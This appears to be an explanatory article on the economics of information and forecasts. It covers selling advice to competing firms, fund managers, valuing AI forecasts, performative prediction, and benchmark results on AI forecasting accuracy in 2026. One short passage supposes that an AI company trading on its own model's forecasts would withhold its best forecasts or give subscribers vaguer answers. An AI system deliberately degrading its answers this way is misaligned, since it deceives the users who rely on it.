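Firms that compete for customers will pay extra to keep advice from their rivals. In the earlier two-firm example, advice on how much to produce is worth 156 to a firm whose rival doesn't have it. If both firms buy it, it is worth only 69 to each, or 138 in total, so the seller earns more by serving one. The seller can charge even more by threatening to serve the rival instead. A firm earns 1,406 if it alone has the advice and 938 if only its rival does, so it would pay up to 468 to be the one that gets it.

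The seller's best plan depends on how the firms compete. *Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) considers a single seller with data about demand and a very large number of firms. If the firms compete by setting prices, each wants to raise its price when the others do. Data is then especially useful to a firm when its rivals use it too, so the seller should give everyone the most precise data. RealPage's rent software seems to fit this case.

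If the firms compete by choosing quantities, each wants to produce less when the others produce more. Shared data lead them all to expand at the same time, which makes the data less valuable. When this effect is strong enough, the seller should turn some firms away or sell everyone less precise data. The table uses the paper's example, in which the seller's data have a precision of 2 and each firm's own information has a precision of 1.

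| Units a firm wants to cut when average output rises by one | Share of firms to serve with full data | Or precision to offer every firm | Extra profit compared with full data for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.67 | 7% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.25 | 41% |
| 20 | 15% | 0.11 | 120% |

In this model, limiting, blurring and mixtures of the two, such as a premium product for some firms and a basic one for others, are equally profitable. None makes up for what the seller loses because the firms compete. In the last row, even the best plan earns less than 4% of what the seller could make from firms that didn't compete. *Selling Information to Competitive Firms* (Kastl, Pagnozzi and Piccolo) describes a similar problem with information about costs. Such information helps firms produce more, which lowers the market price and therefore what they will pay for the information.

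A seller might even mislead one customer to please another, but customers can ignore the advice, which limits how far the seller can do this. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) models merchants who each have to guess which of two products a shopper wants. Suppose a correct guess is worth 10 to a large merchant and 4 to a small one. The large merchant loses 5 when the small one guesses correctly, and the small one loses 2 when the large one does.

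If both merchants always guess correctly, they make 7 in total. They would make 8 if the large merchant were always right and the small one always wrong. But if the two products are equally likely, the small merchant can be right half the time without advice, and won't follow advice that does worse. Together they can therefore make at most 7.5, with perfect advice for the large merchant and worthless advice for the small one. Bonatti and colleagues find that this limit on exclusive advice tightens as competition increases.

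Sometimes the seller competes with the buyer. For example, an online marketplace may have data that would help a merchant choose what to stock, but also run a shop that competes with the merchant. Falconer, Ratha and colleagues (2026), in *Selling Information to a Competitor*, let τ be the seller's loss for each dollar that the buyer gains from better decisions. If the data are worth $100 to the merchant and τ is 0.4, the marketplace loses $40 in its own shop and can gain up to $60 overall by selling. If τ is more than 1, no price that the merchant would accept covers the loss, so the marketplace should not sell the data. In the two-firm example, τ would be 2, because the first firm to follow the advice gains 156 and its rival loses 312.

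Below that limit, stronger competition doesn't necessarily lead the seller to offer vaguer data. If buyers' existing beliefs meet certain conditions, the seller offers full information at a single price, and stronger competition only raises that price, so fewer buyers pay it. The model treats τ as fixed and doesn't include how prices and output in the market would respond.

### Investing for other people

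A forecaster can also keep the forecast secret and use it to manage other people's money. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares this with selling the forecast itself. Running a fund lets the forecaster control how heavily investors trade on the information, while a direct sale can make it easier to charge customers the full value. With simple pricing, the better choice depends on how much of the information the market price reveals. If the fund can charge in more flexible ways, it always earns more than a direct sale.

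Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain why the profit from a fund manager's skill goes to the manager. Investors move money into a fund that they expect to beat the market, but a larger fund moves prices more and runs out of good ideas. Money keeps arriving until investors expect no excess return after fees.

Suppose a manager can beat the market by 6% before trading costs, and those costs rise with the square of the amount actively invested. Trading costs are $1 million a year on $100 million and $9 million on $300 million. The manager charges a 1.5% fee. The manager actively invests at most $300 million, because each dollar beyond that would add more in trading costs than it earns, and puts the rest in an index fund.

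| Fund size | Investors' excess return after fees | Manager's fees |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.5% | $1.5 million |
| $300 million | 1.5% | $4.5 million |
| $600 million | 0 | $9 million |

At $600 million, the manager's skill still produces $9 million a year after trading costs, all of which goes to the manager. A fund that no longer beats the market may therefore have a very good manager. If investors lower their estimate of the manager's skill from 6% to 3%, the fund shrinks to $150 million. Berk and Green fitted their model to how long real funds survive and how investors respond to returns, and estimated that about 80% of managers could earn more than their fees on the first dollar they invest.

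That estimate depends heavily on the model. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) argues that the model mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from investment returns, and proposes an alternative. The criticism casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the idea that investors move money into funds that have done well. If that idea is right, the hedge funds that gained from adopting generative AI may not keep passing that gain on to new investors.

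### What AI companies sell

OpenAI and its main rivals sell general subscriptions to almost anyone who will pay. This makes sense even if crowding reduces the value of some advice, because most uses of AI don't lose value this way. Suppose that when a share λ of people subscribe, a subscription is worth 30 a month for uses such as writing code, plus 10(1 − λ) for share tips. Revenue per person is then λ[30 + 10(1 − λ)], which is 17.5 when half of people subscribe and 30 when everyone does. Serving everyone brings in the most revenue as long as the other uses are worth at least 10, so a company with such a product has little reason to turn customers away to protect the value of its share tips.

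Customers can add something exclusive themselves. The hedge fund company Balyasny (2026), an OpenAI customer, has a team of engineers, researchers and investment specialists that builds its own AI research tools. Other investors can buy access to OpenAI's models but not to those tools.

A general AI model's answers vary, which works a little like Admati and Pfleiderer's separate errors. This variation protects the value of a forecast only to the extent that users' errors are separate from one another.

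An AI company that traded on its own model's forecasts would face the same choice as the marketplace with its own shop. Every subscriber who made the same trade would reduce the company's profit, so the company would have a reason to withhold its best forecasts or give subscribers vaguer answers.

### When rivals sell the same forecast

The results so far assume a single seller. If two sellers have the same share tip and each decides how many customers to serve, together they serve two-thirds of the market at a price of 3.3, and each earns 1.1. With nine sellers, 90% of the market gets the tip and the price falls to 1. If sellers compete on price instead, two are enough to push the price almost to zero, because each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and any customers one turns away go to the other.

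This seems likely for general AI models, since Ross and colleagues did not detect less similarity between models from different companies than between models from the same company. A seller can still limit sales if it has private data or a method that rivals can't copy.

The cost of a forecast can also keep rivals out. If the research behind the tip cost 1.5 per investor in the market, a single seller would make a profit of 1.0, but a second seller would take in only 1.1 and lose money. This protects AI companies from one another much less, because they have already built their models for other purposes and can each produce one more forecast at almost no cost.

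## How to estimate the value that is left

When several companies sell the same forecast cheaply, a user still has to decide whether to act on it. What it is worth to them can be estimated in five steps:

1. Name the decision, and how likely the event would have to be to change it.
2. Name the alternative, meaning the best advice available without the AI.
3. Estimate how many other people will act, and how alike their advice will be.
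4. Work out what adjusts when they do, such as a price, a queue, a rival's plans or what a signal reveals.
5. Decide whose gain counts.

Suppose an importer is worried about a new tariff. Bringing a shipment in early costs an extra $24,000 and saves $60,000 if the tariff takes effect, so it is worthwhile when the chance of the tariff is above 40%. A prediction market puts the chance at 35%, so without other advice the importer would wait.

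An AI model forecasts a 65% chance, while the market price implies 35%. Suppose that on past questions, the most accurate estimate lay a third of the way from the market price to the AI's forecast. That gives an estimate of 45% here, so importing early is worth 0.45 × 60,000 − 24,000 = $3,000 on average. An importer who trusted the AI alone would have expected $15,000. If the AI changes only one decision in ten, with a similar gain each time, its advice is worth about $300 per decision.

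Now suppose that a share λ of importers follow the same advice, and that their rush for ships and warehouses adds $6,000 × λ to each importer's cost. Each importer's gain is then V(λ) = 3,000 − 6,000λ. It falls to zero when half of importers follow the advice and becomes a $3,000 loss when all of them do. If importers use AI models that often disagree, λ includes only those whose model recommends importing early.

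The last step can turn a gain into a loss. The $24,000 pays for real shipping and storage, while the tariff an importer avoids is money the government doesn't collect. If the government and the shipping companies count too, each early shipment makes everyone together $24,000 worse off. Hirshleifer drew this distinction between the private and social value of information in 1971. An importer deciding whether to follow needs V, a trade association deciding whether to send the forecast to all its members needs G, and a government needs W.

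### Advice that repeats what the user already knows

Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, and complements if each is worth more. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which moisture condenses) are complements, because rain is likely when they are close, and you need both to tell whether they are.

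Chen and Waggoner proved that traders in a prediction market rush to use their information when it consists of strong substitutes, and wait as long as possible when it consists of strong complements. An AI model that reads the same news as the traders probably has information that is mostly a substitute for theirs, so the price may already include most of what the model knows.

This is why the second step compares the AI with the best alternative. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) separates the value of replacing an existing forecast from the value of adding to it. The paper measures error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

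Let d be the AI's forecast minus the existing one, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome. The best adjustment moves the existing forecast a fraction −E[de]/E[d²] of the way towards the AI's, where E means the average. This lowers the Brier score by (E[de])²/E[d²]. If the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, E[d²] is 0.04. If E[de] is −0.012, the best adjustment is 30% of the way, and the improvement is 0.0036. If E[de] is zero, the AI adds nothing, however often it disagrees with the existing forecast, because the disagreements don't predict which way that forecast is wrong.

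Tiwari and colleagues tested four freely downloadable models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Yet combining the models with those forecasts improved the score by 3.35%. The models added less where more people had taken part in the market or crowd.

The models also added about half as much when they saw the existing forecast before answering, so it is better to ask an AI model for its own estimate first. These models were fairly small and couldn't search for news, and the figures may differ for the strongest systems.

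### Experiments that vary the share advised

The third and fourth steps are hard to do by guesswork. An ordinary trial doesn't help much, because it compares people who get advice with others in the same place, who may be competing with them.

Suppose 40% of job seekers in a town find work when nobody has advice. Half the job seekers then get advice and follow it, and 43% of them find work, compared with 38% of the rest. An ordinary trial would measure a gain of 5 percentage points, without showing that 2 of those points come from harm to the people without advice.

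A varied-share experiment, like the French job-search study, can reveal that harm. It randomly chooses both the share of people advised in each town and who they are, and the towns without advice show what would have happened otherwise. Let Y1(λ) be the average result of followers and Y0(λ) that of everyone else (F and N in the earlier formulas). Then:

- V = Y1(λ) − Y0(λ) = 43 − 38 = 5 points.
- G = Y1(λ) − Y0(0) = 43 − 40 = 3 points.
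- W = λY1(λ) + (1 − λ)Y0(λ) − Y0(0) = 40.5 − 40 = 0.5 points.

In a town with 1,000 job seekers, advising 500 of them helps 15 more of that group find work, but 10 fewer of the others do, so the net gain is 5 jobs. The ordinary trial compares the two groups, which gives an estimate of 25. If advice costs $100 a person, each extra job costs $10,000, rather than the $2,000 estimated from the trial.

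These experiments need many places, even if each has thousands of people. Suppose employment rates differ between towns by a standard deviation of 4 points for reasons unrelated to the advice. With 50 towns that get advice and 50 that don't, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/50) = 0.8 points. That is precise enough to detect a G of 3 but not a W of 0.5. To cut the standard error to 0.2, the experiment would need 800 towns in each group. V is easier to measure because it compares people in the same town, so the figure that matters most for public policy is usually the least certain.

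The places also have to be fairly separate, so that advice in one doesn't affect people in the next, as it could in the Danish study. A world stock market can't be divided up like this, so researchers have to rely on events such as ChatGPT outages, which show the effect of a drop in λ for a few hours but not the effect of years of wide use.

### What a fading edge is worth in total

A trading edge may lose value over time as more people find it. If it starts at V₀ a day and halves every h days, it is worth V₀ × 2^(−t/h) after t days. Adding up all the days gives

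total value = V₀ × h / ln 2,

or about 1.44 × V₀ × h. An edge of 10 basis points a day with a half-life of 30 days is worth about 433 basis points in all, before costs. That is $43,300 for someone who keeps $1 million invested in it. Half of the total comes in the first 30 days, so an investor who starts a month late gets about 216 basis points.

Trading costs greatly reduce the total. If they are 4 basis points a day, the edge stops being profitable after about 40 days, when it has fallen to the same level. Over those 40 days it earns 260 basis points and costs 159, which leaves 101. If wider use of AI shortened the half-life to 10 days, only about 34 would be left.

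The formula assumes that the edge eventually disappears, but the return patterns that academics published seem to have lost about half their real value and kept some of the rest for years. For an edge like that, the formula applies only to the part that fades, so the lasting part has to be added separately.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Accuracy is the wrong measure of a forecast's value if the forecast changes the outcome. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, doctors predict illness partly to prevent it. Suppose a model warns 100 patients that each has a 30% risk of illness. They change their habits, and only 10 fall ill. The forecast looks three times too high, although the warning prevented 20 cases. A model retrained on these records might rate such patients as low risk and stop warning them.

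In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes reliable public forecasts of the economy impossible. A forecaster can try to allow for people's reactions, but people then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in separate work, found a way to avoid this regress.

Suppose an app publishes a probability p that a bridge will jam, and drivers avoid the bridge more when p is higher. The actual chance of a jam is

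f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If the app publishes 80%, the chance falls to 32%. If it then publishes 32%, the chance rises to 61%. But if it publishes 50%, the chance is 0.8 − 0.3 = 50%, and the forecast is right. A value where f(p) = p is called a fixed point. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why there must be one whenever people's response is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. The graph of f is then an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right, so it has to touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

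However, people's responses can change abruptly. If every driver avoids the bridge once the forecast reaches 50%, the chance of a jam might drop from 90% to 10%, so no single forecast would be right. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

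*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can still pass a broad range of accuracy checks if they can choose their forecasts partly at random. In the bridge example, an app could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half. Jams would happen half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average, although neither figure would be right by itself.

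Perdomo and co-authors extended fixed points to machine learning in 2020. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining reaches such a model if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions. In the bridge example, the forecasts go from 80% to 32%, 61%, 43% and 54%, and eventually settle at 50%, because each change in the forecast moves the outcome by only 0.6 times as much. If the chance of a jam were 1 minus the forecast, the forecasts would swing between 80% and 20% forever.

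Even when an accurate forecast exists, it may not be the most useful one. The table shows the average Brier score for three forecasts about the bridge.

| Published chance of a jam | Actual chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.80 |

Forecasts of a 0% and a 100% chance of a jam are equally inaccurate, but jams are four times as common after a 0% forecast. Exaggerating the chance wouldn't work for long, because drivers would notice that jams forecast as certain happen only one time in five. It is better to publish both the chance of a jam if drivers respond to the forecast and the chance if they don't. Comparing the jams a warning prevents with the time drivers spend on detours would give an estimate of its value.

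The problem is different when people make a forecast come true. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this by moving the true probability part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and that chance moves halfway towards the forecast. A forecast of 60% leaves the chance unchanged and gets an average Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and gets a better score, 0.20. Paying forecasters for accuracy would therefore reward them for exaggerating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving accuracy by changing the outcome "steering", as opposed to "learning", and connect it to the power of large online platforms.

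Forecasts can be right on average without being informative. If an event's probability always matches the forecast, someone who always says 50% will be perfectly calibrated, since the event will happen half the time. But nobody learns anything from that forecast, and a forecast of 0% or 100% would have come true every time. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every check of this kind and still have the worst accuracy score of any available forecasts.

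### How accurate AI forecasts were in late 2026

Most forecasts have little effect on the events they predict, and accuracy still matters for these. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so the choice of AI system matters a great deal. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents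 held five of the top ten places in August in the summer's Metaculus Cup, an open tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. As Epoch AI explains, ForecastBench asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, which rules out memorised answers. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' results come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the Institute admits that the comparison gets less reliable over time. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because the people and the bots competed in the same season.

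For someone deciding whether to use an AI forecast, the more important comparison is often with a market price, which is free to look up. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets. Of 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI, 442 were reliably worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests.

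That is a demanding standard, because the price given with each question was ten days older. But about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the older price, which scored 70.9 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. In the benchmark's own runs, standard AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it.

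The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6. Without the correction, both beat the due-date price by more than chance would easily explain. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because others had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is weaker for Cassi, since the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for doing well on largely the same questions.

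Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measured how much AI forecasts improve a prediction that already uses the market price. Standard runs of leading models added about 0.001 nats (a unit of information), which is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from 60% to 60.06%. This gain did not rise between 2024 and May 2026. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, which is like raising that probability from 60% to 65.6%, but this figure comes from only one round of questions. AI systems that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more than standard models. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems itself.

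These findings don't rule out profits for specialised systems. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a founder at a conference says that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, but with many founders there, one could have had a result like this by luck.

Many decisions need conditional forecasts. A government considering a policy, for example, wants to know what will happen if it adopts the policy and what will happen if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on these questions in a test about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters.

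A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. For example, the economy may tend to do badly after a party wins an election because a weak economy helped the party win, not because of its policies. To test whether AI can tell these two explanations apart, researchers are using a computer strategy game, which they can replay from the same point with one thing changed. Forecasts of AI itself are also weak, because both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

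### What decisions the forecasts have changed

There is much less evidence about decisions than about accuracy. In a review of prediction markets in Asterisk (2026), the head of an AI forecasting company, who used to work at Metaculus, writes that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact". When Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, no hospital system or government health body seems to have used them.

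This is partly because many forecasts are substitutes for information people already have. Among markets that help readers interpret economic and political news, 85% of the money traded was on US interest rates, which professional economists and older financial markets already forecast. The review is more positive about markets on tariffs and those on war and other risks. It names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war. Its one firm example of a changed decision is from February 2020, when Metaculus's forecasts about Covid-19 led the author to cancel a trip that would have left him stranded.

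Companies rarely explain their decisions publicly, so forecasts may have changed more decisions than is publicly known. AI could also increase that number, because people can now ask a chatbot about their own plans instead of looking for a prediction market that covers them.

The five steps suggest that AI forecasts are worth most for such questions. Suppose a builder asks whether a particular supplier is likely to deliver late. No market price already reflects the answer, few other people will act on it, and switching suppliers would barely affect prices. The forecast could be valuable even if the AI is no better than a good human forecaster, because the builder would otherwise have to guess. But the tournaments and benchmarks mostly cover public events, and an AI model's record on elections and interest rates may be a poor guide to how well it predicts one supplier's deliveries. A builder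 could easily check this by recording the AI's forecasts and their own for a few months, then comparing both with what happened.
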